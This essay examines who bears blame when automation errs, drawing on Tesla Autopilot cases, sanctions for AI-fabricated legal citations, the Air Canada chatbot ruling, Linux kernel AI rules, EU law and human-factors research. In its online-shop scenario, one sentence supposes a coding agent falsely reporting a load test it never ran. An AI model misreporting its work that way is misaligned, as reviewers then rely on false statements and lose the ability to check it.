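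Criminal courts don't divide fault by percentage. They either convict a driver of an offence or don't, even if a civil jury would put part of the blame on the manufacturer. In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Model S left a motorway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot on, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter, which led to a conviction without an admission of guilt, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

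### The driver's duty and the manufacturer's design

Tesla argues that McGee accepted the duty to watch, understood it, and broke it. Only he could decide whether to pick up the phone. He also chose to exceed the car's speed limit and to restart Autopilot after each strikeout. If a manufacturer has to pay whenever a driver ignores clear instructions, careful drivers may pay for reckless ones through higher prices, or lose features they use responsibly.

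The opposing argument is that Tesla chose how to divide the driving, gave the system a name that suggested more than it could do, and sold it to people who it knew would not always do their part. The NTSB had warned carmakers about this two years before the crash. After the crash, US regulators concluded that Autopilot had a high degree of control over the car but weak safeguards on its use. In December 2025, a California judge ruled that Tesla's use of the name in its marketing was misleading. These last two findings came too late to show what Tesla knew in 2019, but they support the claim that the design was poor.

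The 23 strikeouts help both sides. McGee was warned far more often than an ordinary driver that he wasn't doing his part. But Tesla also had evidence that its warnings did not work on him, and it could have made him wait longer before using Autopilot again. This is a good reason for a jury to hold both responsible and assign the driver the larger share of the fault.

Allowing a driver to restart a system too easily is a serious design fault, but it does not by itself show the disregard for life, close to manslaughter, that would justify $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla's public claims about Autopilot and its decision not to restrict the system after the NTSB's warning bring it nearer to that standard. Whether they are enough is a closer question than whether the design was defective.

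A jury verdict also comes too late to guide drivers. The verdict in Benavides took more than six years to reach and binds only the parties, so a driver who later uses a similar system can't tell from it what share of the blame she would bear.

### Settling the question by statute

The United Kingdom has tried to decide part of the question in advance. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to regulators for how the vehicle drives.

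While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge". She is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, such as running a red light or speeding, but she still has to carry insurance and be fit to drive. If the car signals her to take over, her immunity lasts until a set transition period ends. She then has a driver's legal responsibilities again, whether or not she has taken the wheel.

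A separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. When an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian therefore doesn't have to prove that a design was defective.

None of this would have protected McGee, because Autopilot needed a person to monitor it and so could not have qualified as self-driving. He would have been an ordinary driver under British law too. The Act's threshold for self-driving is roughly the line between Levels 2 and 3 in J3016. Below that line, a British court would still have to consider the driver's negligence and any defect in the car.

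The Act addresses one complaint from the Benavides case by making it an offence for a business to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether the vehicle can safely drive itself. A prosecutor would not have to wait for a crash or prove that a particular driver believed the advertising.

A fixed transition period gives the user-in-charge more certainty than an American jury can, but when it ends, the slowest drivers may become legally responsible for the car before they have worked out what is happening around it. A longer period would protect them better, but the car would have to drive itself safely throughout. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so British courts have yet to deal with such a case.

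## Who answers for an agent's work that a person has approved?

The jury in the Benavides case split the fault for a crash between the driver and Tesla. But when a machine drafts a court filing or code and a person signs it, existing rules usually hold the signer responsible for all of it. That is fair if the signer could check the work, had time to do so, and was free to refuse, but less fair if they had four minutes to review it and a long queue of other work.

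### Three accounts of blame and control

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine meets this condition because the manual describes what the machine will do. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the result, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else.

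Matthias argues that machines that learn break this arrangement. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible.

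In a footnote about a system that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias rejects the obvious solution of having an expert check the machine's output and take responsibility for it. The system is meant for places that have no expert, and he writes that if every machine could have one, nobody would need the machine. This is wrong about coding agents, which can save time even when someone checks their work. But his point does apply once a team merges more changes than its members can read.

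Matthias also seems to require too much control before someone counts as responsible. A shop that lets an agent edit its payment code knows that agents make mistakes, even if it can't predict the next one. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee what will happen in a particular case. Yet a restaurant that leaves chicken out overnight is responsible if customers fall ill, even though it couldn't have predicted which ones would.

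Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes a different problem, in which people blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who had little control over a machine but takes the blame for an accident, which protects the machine's reputation.

Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that had started automatically to cool the reactor, which made the accident much worse. But no instrument directly showed them the cooling water level in the steam generator, and the indirect reading they used was misleading. The plant's managers had also ignored earlier trouble with the filters where the accident began. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

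Elish finds that aviation certification can place the blame for an accident on the pilot. An autopilot counts as working correctly under its certification as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the way the pilot and the autopilot interact then causes an accident, only the pilot can formally have failed. A coding agent that comes with the instruction "always review the output" puts the reviewer in a similar position.

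The nearest person sometimes did have control, which is a problem for Elish's idea. In one of her own examples, Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. She writes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall, although confusing alarms and a lack of practice made this harder. To call someone a crumple zone, we need evidence of what that person could have known and done.

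Elish also limits her claim to how the press and the public see blame, rather than legal liability, and she notes that operators aren't always blamed. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press reports blamed the computer instead of the technicians.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to specify how much control is enough. They wrote mainly about weapons, but intended the account to cover other systems too. Having a person "in the loop" is insufficient, because she may only be pressing a button when a light comes on. They set two conditions:

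- **Tracking.** The system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them.
- **Tracing.** It is possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system.

They illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It gave good results because most of the wolf photographs had snow. The agent that took customers' time zones from their home addresses failed in the same way. Its code gives the right answer for every customer who is at home, so a reviewer could try it several times without noticing that it uses the customer's home address instead of their current location.

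Tracing explains how someone can be responsible for a mistake she could not have prevented at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but she is responsible for it because she chose to drink. By the same reasoning, the manager who decided that reviews should take four minutes may be responsible for a careless one.

The weak point of this account is that it leaves open whose reasons the system has to track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the reasons could be a designer's or a legislator's instead of the operator's, and that people may disagree about which ones are relevant. An agent that ends discounts early might track the finance director's reasons very well without tracking the customers' at all. Someone has to decide whose reasons count before the account can be used to judge whether the agent was under control.

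### When a lawyer signs what a machine wrote

US courts have had many chances to decide who is responsible for a draft written by a machine. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for an injured airline passenger cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz had done the research. Peter LoDuca, who signed the filing, swore that he had played no part in the research, according to Hinshaw's *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT* (2023). Judge Castel still fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, Legal Dive reports. He wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers have to act as gatekeepers for the accuracy of their filings.

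The judge also found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith. According to *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, he made this finding because they had deliberately avoided the truth and misled the court, not because they had used AI. He thought the case would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after he questioned the citations.

Some penalties in 2026 were much heavier. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in which 14 of the 60 decisions cited in one brief did not exist. The defendant's lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. While the court was considering sanctions, he submitted another invented case. In February, Judge Failla entered a default judgment, so the client lost the case because of the lawyer's conduct. In October,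 she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs personally.

The judge said the lawyer would have broken Rule 11 even if his account were entirely true, because he had filed cases without reading them. Any number of checks by an AI system did not replace his own. The client may have lost the most, although it had hired a lawyer because it could not do this work itself.

In another New York case, a lawyer had let other people use his login to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One filing still contained a line in which an AI tool offered "a revised and more coherent version of the text". Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) notes that the magistrate judge treated the AI drafting as evidence that he had abandoned duties he could not delegate, but did not recommend sanctions for the drafting itself. A developer whose agent opens and approves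 pull requests under her name takes a similar risk.

Heavy penalties have not solved the problem. Rodriguez (2026), in an overview of such decisions, finds that judges apply Rule 11 inconsistently and that the sanctions have failed as a deterrent. Penalties include fines, lost cases and removal from the case. In November, a Massachusetts judge declined to reverse a California lawyer's removal (Muyskens (2026), in *Atty Can't Duck Sanctions Over Alleged AI Fake Citations*). The penalties vary partly because the lawyers behaved differently. But cases continue to appear, which suggests that making signers responsible does not reliably make them check.

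### When nobody signs

In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about a chatbot's answer that no employee had reviewed before it reached the customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

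The tribunal avoided the gap that Matthias describes by considering how much care Air Canada had taken over a tool it had put on its own website, rather than whether anyone at the company could have predicted that particular answer.

If an employee had approved the chatbot's message before it went out, the airline would presumably still have owed Moffatt the money, but it would have had an employee to blame.

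### What a signature means for the Linux kernel

Version 7.0 of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, came out in 2026 with rules on AI help. These rules, titled *AI Coding Assistants*, forbid AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line that a contribution needs. A person has to review all the AI-generated code, add the line, and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

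A contributor who adds the Signed-off-by line certifies, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. They do not promise that the code works. Responsibility for faults is mostly a matter of custom, and means answering questions and fixing what breaks. The Linux kernel's licence disclaims liability as far as the law allows, so a company whose servers crash could not normally demand compensation from the person who signed.

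Unlike the lawyers' cases, the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* requires contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. They should also disclose which tools they used and, for code generated from a few prompts, the prompts. Maintainers, who decide what goes into the kernel, may reject generated code outright, ask for extra tests, or give it lower priority than work written by people. They therefore don't have to review all the generated code they receive, however much there is.

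Disclosure has been harder to agree on. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* reports that changes made with AI help should carry an "Assisted-by" tag. In July, Brauner (2026) proposed in *coding-assistants* that the tag should no longer name the model, because this advertised proprietary software and told readers little. According to the discussion of his proposal, one maintainer was removing the tags altogether. A tag can help people find related faults later, but it doesn't reduce the signer's responsibility.

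### When it is fair to hold the signer responsible

There are good practical reasons to hold the signer fully responsible. A judge can see who signed a brief without investigating how that person wrote it. The signer was also the last person who could have stopped the mistake, and usually chose to use the tool and benefited from the time it saved. A model cannot pay a fine or lose a licence to practise.

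The lawyers' cases easily meet the three conditions. A lawyer can find out in a few minutes whether a decision exists, and can leave out any decision he has not read. Code review often doesn't meet them. A reviewer can't look up in a database whether the time-zone code is right, and at some companies the number of changes has grown much faster than the number of reviewers. If his manager counts merged changes and his colleagues resent delays, he may also be free to refuse only in theory.

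A magistrate judge in Delaware may have taken a lawyer's lack of time into account. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that three lawyers broke professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but that the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, said that he had received the filing at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. His candour may have helped him as much as the lack of time. The judge still found that he had broken the rules, so a late filing may reduce the penalty without removing the duty.

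These cases are probably the nearest precedents for harm done by an agent whose action a person approved, but they don't apply perfectly because judges have special powers over the lawyers who appear before them. A customer harmed by an agent's mistake would have to rely on ordinary contract, negligence or consumer law, and would usually sue the shop instead of the reviewer.

### What European law shifts to companies

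The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects, much as Florida law does. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date.

Suppose an agent changes an app that controls home boilers, an engineer approves the change, and a boiler overheats and burns a kitchen. If the app was defective, its maker has to compensate the homeowner, however carefully the engineer read the change. A mistake by an outside contractor who reviewed the change doesn't reduce what the maker owes the homeowner.

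The homeowner would find it harder to claim from the coding agent's developer, because the agent was used to write the app but is not part of it. But if a model were built into the app, its developer could count as the manufacturer of a defective component. The directive covers injury and damage to private property or data, but not a business's lost sales, so the online shop could not use it to recover the cost of an outage.

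The EU's AI Act addresses the reviewer's situation more directly. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust its output too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A company that made someone approve decisions he had no authority to reject would break this rule.

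The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that edits discount codes is unlikely to count as high-risk. Most software teams therefore have no legal duty to follow Article 26, but it is a sensible standard to copy.

### A merged change that stops the checkout

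Suppose the shop's agent corrects the expiry time by adding code that looks up the customer's location through an outside service whenever someone opens the checkout page. The tests pass because they simulate one customer at a time. A colleague approves the change and merges it. On the first evening of a sale, the outside service can't keep up with the requests, and for three hours nobody can pay.

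| Party | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The developer who requested the change | What the change was for, and that a sale was coming | Told the agent not to add outside services, or read the change before requesting a review |
| The reviewer | That the change added an outside service, if he read that far, but not that a sale was coming | Asked for a test with many customers at once, or refused to approve |
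| The shop, as employer | How many changes each reviewer had waiting, and that no test covered heavy traffic | Given reviewers more time, required such a test, or released the change to a few customers first |
| The model's developer | Roughly how often its agent makes such mistakes, but nothing about the shop's traffic | Trained the agent to point out new outside services, or warned users about the weakness |

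The shop answers to its customers for all of this, as Air Canada did for its chatbot. How it should divide the blame internally depends on facts that the approval doesn't record. If the reviewer had an hour, could have refused, and approved the change without opening it, he deserves most of the blame. If he had four minutes and eleven other changes waiting, most of it belongs to whoever set up the reviews that way. The developer who made the request shares the blame in either case, because only she knew about both the change and the sale.

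The log shows the reviewer's name beside the approval either way. The manager who investigates may also have set the pace of reviews, and so has a reason not to investigate beyond the reviewer. A moral crumple zone could form this way without any press coverage.

The model's developer has the weakest connection to this outage, since it could not have known about the sale. Its share of the responsibility would grow if the agent had reported passing a heavy-traffic test that it never ran, because the reviewer would then have relied on a false statement. Even then, the shop might recover little from the developer, since suppliers of business software commonly limit their liability by contract.

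The shop could make later disputes easier to settle by having reviewers state what they checked. If an approval reads "checked prices and permissions, did not check behaviour under load", the reviewer answers only for the checks he made. The developer also learns, before the sale starts, that nobody has tested the checkout with many customers at once.

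## Which divisions of a task hold together, and which leave a gap?

When a reviewer writes down what he checked, his colleagues can see what nobody has checked. Finding such gaps earlier, while the team is still deciding who does what, would be better. Human factors researchers have published requirements for dividing work between people and machines, mostly for cockpits, control rooms and robots. With a few additions, these requirements can also serve as a test for cars and coding agents.

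### Where the conditions come from

In *Requirements for effective function allocation*, Feigh and Pritchett list five requirements. Each party must be able to perform each function it receives, and all of them together. The division must work with a reasonable amount of coordination and suit how the work changes over time. Designers should also choose it deliberately and early, because changing it after building the technology may cost too much.

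The tasks left to humans are harder to handle together than they sound, because work arrives in bursts. An autopilot lightens a crew's average workload, but when a controller changes the route, the pilots may have to reprogram the autopilot, answer the controller and find new charts all at once. A designer who looks only at the average will conclude that the pilots have plenty of time.

Feigh and Pritchett also separate authority from responsibility. Whoever carries out a function has authority over it, and whoever has to account for the outcome is responsible. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods imagined a computer consultant that has the authority while its user keeps the responsibility. It asks the user for data and returns a solution, which the user can only accept or reject. The user still answers for the result, whereas people who refer a problem to a human specialist usually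 hand over the responsibility too. Woods called the user's position a double-bind. He expected users to either accept or reject everything, because the consequences of wrongly overriding the machine would be too serious for them.

Written procedures can create the same double-bind as computers. *Behind Human Error*, which Woods co-wrote, recounts a study by Hirschhorn of a nuclear plant whose managers demanded word-for-word compliance with written procedures. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other, so workers were at fault whether they followed a bad procedure or departed from it. They coped by "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". The book also quotes Billings, who worked on cockpit automation, on the principle that people can remain responsible for safety only if they keep effective authority.

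Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, approach the problem from robotics and name three things that people and robots need from each other:

- **Observability.** Each party can see what matters about the other's state and about the task.
- **Predictability.** Each can anticipate the other well enough to plan its own actions.
- **Directability.** Each can influence what the other does.

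An earlier paper, *How to make automated systems team players*, calls for observability and directability from the start of design. Johnson and colleagues add that designers should aim for enough of each property, not the maximum, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

Six conditions follow from this work, some directly and some only by combining it with other evidence:

| Condition | Test question | Basis |
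|---|---|---|
| One named owner | Who has to do this part? | A synthesis of Feigh and Pritchett's call for deliberate allocation and J3016's rule that every subtask belongs to someone |
| Sight | Can the owner see what it needs to do the part? | Observability, from Johnson and colleagues |
| Time and means | Can the owner act soon enough, even at the busiest moment? | Feigh and Pritchett's requirements on capability, with directability from Johnson and colleagues |
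| Cheap checking | Can the checker judge the result without producing it again? | A synthesis that starts from Woods |
| Visible handover | When the part changes hands, does everyone involved notice? | A synthesis of predictability and the research on mode confusion |
| Power to refuse | Can whoever answers for the result say no to it? | The double-bind in Woods, and Billings's principle in *Behind Human Error* |

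The least established condition is that checking the machine's work must take less work than doing the task. Woods observes that a user can check a machine's solution by working out her own and comparing the two. This takes at least as long as doing the job without the machine, and it adds a second attempt rather than a different kind of check. He quotes a complaint about a program that lays out circuits. When it leaves five wires unconnected, the engineer doesn't know why it placed the rest as it did and has to rethink the whole design. This doesn't prove that the condition always applies, since a full second calculation may be worth the time for a dangerous operation. But if a team adopts a machine to save time, people will be tempted to skip slow checks.

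Other people can still watch a task that has one named owner. Two pilots, for example, can both monitor the airspeed, as long as both know which of them has to correct it.

### Eight divisions compared

The table lists the condition most likely to fail first in each division. These are judgements about a typical car and a team like the online shop's, and a better design or a worse-run team could change them.

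| Division | First condition to fail | How it fails | Does it hold together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car controls only the speed | Sight | The driver may not be able to tell that the system is ignoring a stopped car | Usually |
| The car only steers | Visible handover | On a straight road, nothing feels different when the steering switches off | Probably, though there is less evidence |
| The car does both and the driver watches | Time and means | The driver is looking elsewhere when a hazard appears | Not reliably |
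| An agent writes the code; people test and merge it | Time and means | Changes arrive faster than people can test them | Yes, if the team limits the number of changes |
| An agent writes and tests; people merge | Cheap checking | The tests may repeat the agent's misreading, so the reviewer has to work out the right answer himself | Only where correct behaviour is easy to verify |
| An agent does everything up to and including release; people monitor | Power to refuse | Customers get the change before anyone can reject it | Only where mistakes are cheap and easy to undo |
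| A person writes; an agent reviews | One named owner | Everyone assumes that somebody else has judged whether the change makes sense | Yes, if the author keeps that job |
| An agent handles routine cases and refers the rest | Sight | People own the exceptions but see only those the agent refers | Only if people also sample the routine cases |

Each of the six conditions applies to one part of the task at a time, so a division can meet them all and still fail because its parts interfere with each other, as steering and speed do in a slippery bend. Feigh and Pritchett's requirement that a division suit the changing work covers this, but checking that requirement takes an analysis of the particular task and can't be reduced to one question.

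**Steering and speed with a watching driver.** This division works well in principle. J3016 gives the driver every subtask that the system does not perform, and she can see the road and overrule the system by braking. But the division fails to give her the time and means to intervene, because being able to brake is of little use once she has stopped watching. Feigh and Pritchett ask whether each party can do its whole job under realistic conditions, and the evidence on drivers who supervise these systems suggests that many can't.

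Automating only speed control avoids most of this problem. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier research, reports that a driver using adaptive cruise control still has to attend to the road, while a driver in a highly automated car can turn to other things. A Level 2 driver can easily look away but still has to watch the road. The review also found that drivers using either adaptive cruise control or high automation lose track of the traffic when they do something else, so automating only speed control doesn't protect a driver who picks up her phone.

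At the shop, the agent writes both the code and the tests, and the reviewer can read all the code and reject it. But the agent's passing tests show only that they agree with its code. To check whether the discount works for the customer from Madrid who is visiting New York, the reviewer has to return to the specification, decide which time zone it means and calculate when the discount should expire, which is the hardest part of the developer's job.

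*Behind Human Error* explains that a person who must judge a machine's solution can fail by rejecting a sound one, by accepting a bad one, or by rightly suspecting a fault but not finding it. A reviewer with a queue of changes and a screen full of passed tests will probably accept. He would be much less likely to fail if the developer had written down the expected expiry times first.

**When an agent releases its own work**, the engineer on call can watch a dashboard and restore the previous version, but she cannot refuse a release. Suppose the time-zone mistake overcharges 40 customers an hour. The dashboard may show nothing unusual, since a wrong price does not look like an error. If the first complaint arrives after five hours, 200 customers will have paid too much before she can act.

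The shop could release each change to 5% of customers first. The same mistake would then overcharge two people an hour, although the first complaint might also take much longer to arrive. Or the shop could leave the release as it is and make the manager who let the agent release changes answer for the harm, while the engineer answers only for how quickly she responds. That would also end the double-bind, because the manager could have refused the arrangement, but it would not reduce the harm to the 200 customers.

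### Can automating less be safer than automating more?

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compares manual control of a weapon system with two degrees of automation. In the partial version, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation. Manual control produced more tracking errors than either degree of automation, so the experiment supports partial automation over both full automation and manual control.

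A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Jamieson and Skraaning discuss in a reply to another researcher, found a similar pattern in other kinds of work. It ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and measured whether performance rose or fell with rank, on a scale from −1 (always fell) to +1 (always rose). Routine performance clearly rose (average 0.51). But people performed worse when the automation failed and they had to take over (−0.34), and they were less aware of the situation (−0.29). The evidence for these two declines is weaker than for the gain.

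The harm was most likely to appear when automation selected the action as well as analysing information. An agent that lists every place where the shop's code converts a time zone is only analysing information, which is safer. If it also decides which conversions to change, it is selecting the action, even if a person approves the result.

Johnson (2025), writing about industrial work, treats the trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failure as clear. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like those in the meta-analysis can predict what happens in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. They would rather derive design principles from observations of complex work. Their objection is a good reason not to treat the meta-analysis as a rule, but it isn't evidence that more automation is safer.

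The case for automating more begins with the routine gain, since most work is routine. Suppose that a less automated system has 10 accidents per million trips in normal operation, and a more automated one has 6. When the machine fails, people prevent an accident 90% of the time with the less automated system but only 70% of the time with the other. If the machine fails F times per million trips in both, the total numbers of accidents are:

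- Less automation: 10 + 0.1F
- More automation: 6 + 0.3F

The totals are equal when F is 20, and more automation is safer only when the machine fails less often than that. These numbers are invented, and they don't account for people getting less practice when failures are rarer. At 10 failures per million trips, for example, more automation results in 9 accidents instead of 11, but that advantage disappears if people's success rate drops to 50%.

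Some functions also avoid the trade-off. Automatic emergency braking, which was associated with fewer crashes in the IIHS studies, takes nothing away from the driver's job. A supporter of more automation could argue that the problem is dividing the task at all. *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods* has designers ask first whether complete automation is mandatory or achievable, and divide the work only if either answer is no. If a machine can do the whole task, nobody has to watch it or take over, and most of the six conditions become easy to meet.

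That argument is sound for a driverless shuttle on an enclosed route. It is much weaker for a machine that can do nearly everything, because a person must still handle the last few cases and has less practice and less to do. Automating less can therefore be safer while failures remain reasonably common, provided the remaining work keeps the person involved.

The number of automated functions doesn't show which system is safer. Feigh and Pritchett point out that at a low level of automation, where the system only suggests an action, the suggestion can in effect become an order if the person is too busy to judge it. *Designing automation for human use* (2000) makes the effect on human performance the main criterion for deciding what to automate, which seems a better starting point than the amount of automation.

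### Should the machine or the person fill the gap?

A designer who finds a gap can give the missing subfunction to the machine or give the person something active to do. Johnson and colleagues' experience with a robot is a good argument for involving the person.

A team entered a contest in which an operator remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot. For a task that required picking up a hose, the team recorded a successful grasp and replayed it as a script, but the robot could not detect whether it was holding the hose, and the script gave the operator no chance to check. After many failures, the team let the operator step through the script and see each action before it happened. But when something went wrong, she could only abandon the script and write a new one, so the team also let her change, repeat or skip a step.

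In the five scored attempts at this task, the team used 50 scripts, half of which ran without intervention. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered each time. It won the 26-team contest with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. The win had other causes, including a reliable method of walking. The team was also assessing its own approach. The change to the scripts is more convincing evidence for the approach than the final score, because the same team had already seen the fully scripted version fail.

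Keeping the operator involved took work. On average, the team paused the scripts nine times per attempt and made seven corrections. That is manageable for one robot in a half-hour attempt, but not for someone who supervises a hundred. A sensor that could confirm the grasp would remove many of the pauses, and it would work just as well at the end of a long shift. The same reasoning supports automation on the road. The driver in San Antonio had the means to stop, but a car that reliably braked for stationary vehicles at motorway speed would have helped him without requiring him to look up.

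Automating another subfunction can also move the gap rather than close it. A Level 3 car monitors the road itself, but a person still has to take over driving when the car reaches its limits. An agent that writes tests for its own code completes the testing step, but the tests rely on the same reading of the specification as the code.

An active step can keep the person busy without helping her do the rest of her task. A driver who touches the wheel to silence a warning learns nothing about the stopped car ahead. Feigh and Pritchett recommend roles whose functions draw on the same information, which helps to distinguish useful steps from pointless ones. Writing a test for travelling customers is useful by this standard, because the developer needs the same knowledge to judge the agent's change. Approving forty formatting corrections would keep her just as busy but teach her very little.

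One compromise is to move functions between the human and the machine as circumstances change. A car could hand the steering back for a few minutes when the driver's attention fades. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's bad effects to designers who fix its type and level in advance. But Johnson and colleagues, who have worked on adjustable systems, say it is hard to know what to adjust and when. Each change is also another handover that the driver has to notice, probably when she isn't paying attention.

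Woods suggests reversing the roles instead, so that the person makes the plan and the machine criticizes it by pointing out side effects or unmet conditions. Feigh and Pritchett note that Fitts proposed something similar in 1951, writing that "machines should monitor men". At the shop, the developer would sketch how discount codes should expire, and the agent would point out that her sketch does not cover customers who are travelling. This takes her more work at the start than simply asking for the change, but she makes the decision while it is still easy to change.

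The machine should get the missing subfunction if it can do the whole job and someone can test that it does. Braking for a stopped car at night is a good candidate, because a carmaker can't give the driver any task that will make her look up every time. The choice of time zone should stay with a person at the shop, because an agent can't learn from the code what the shop has promised its customers.
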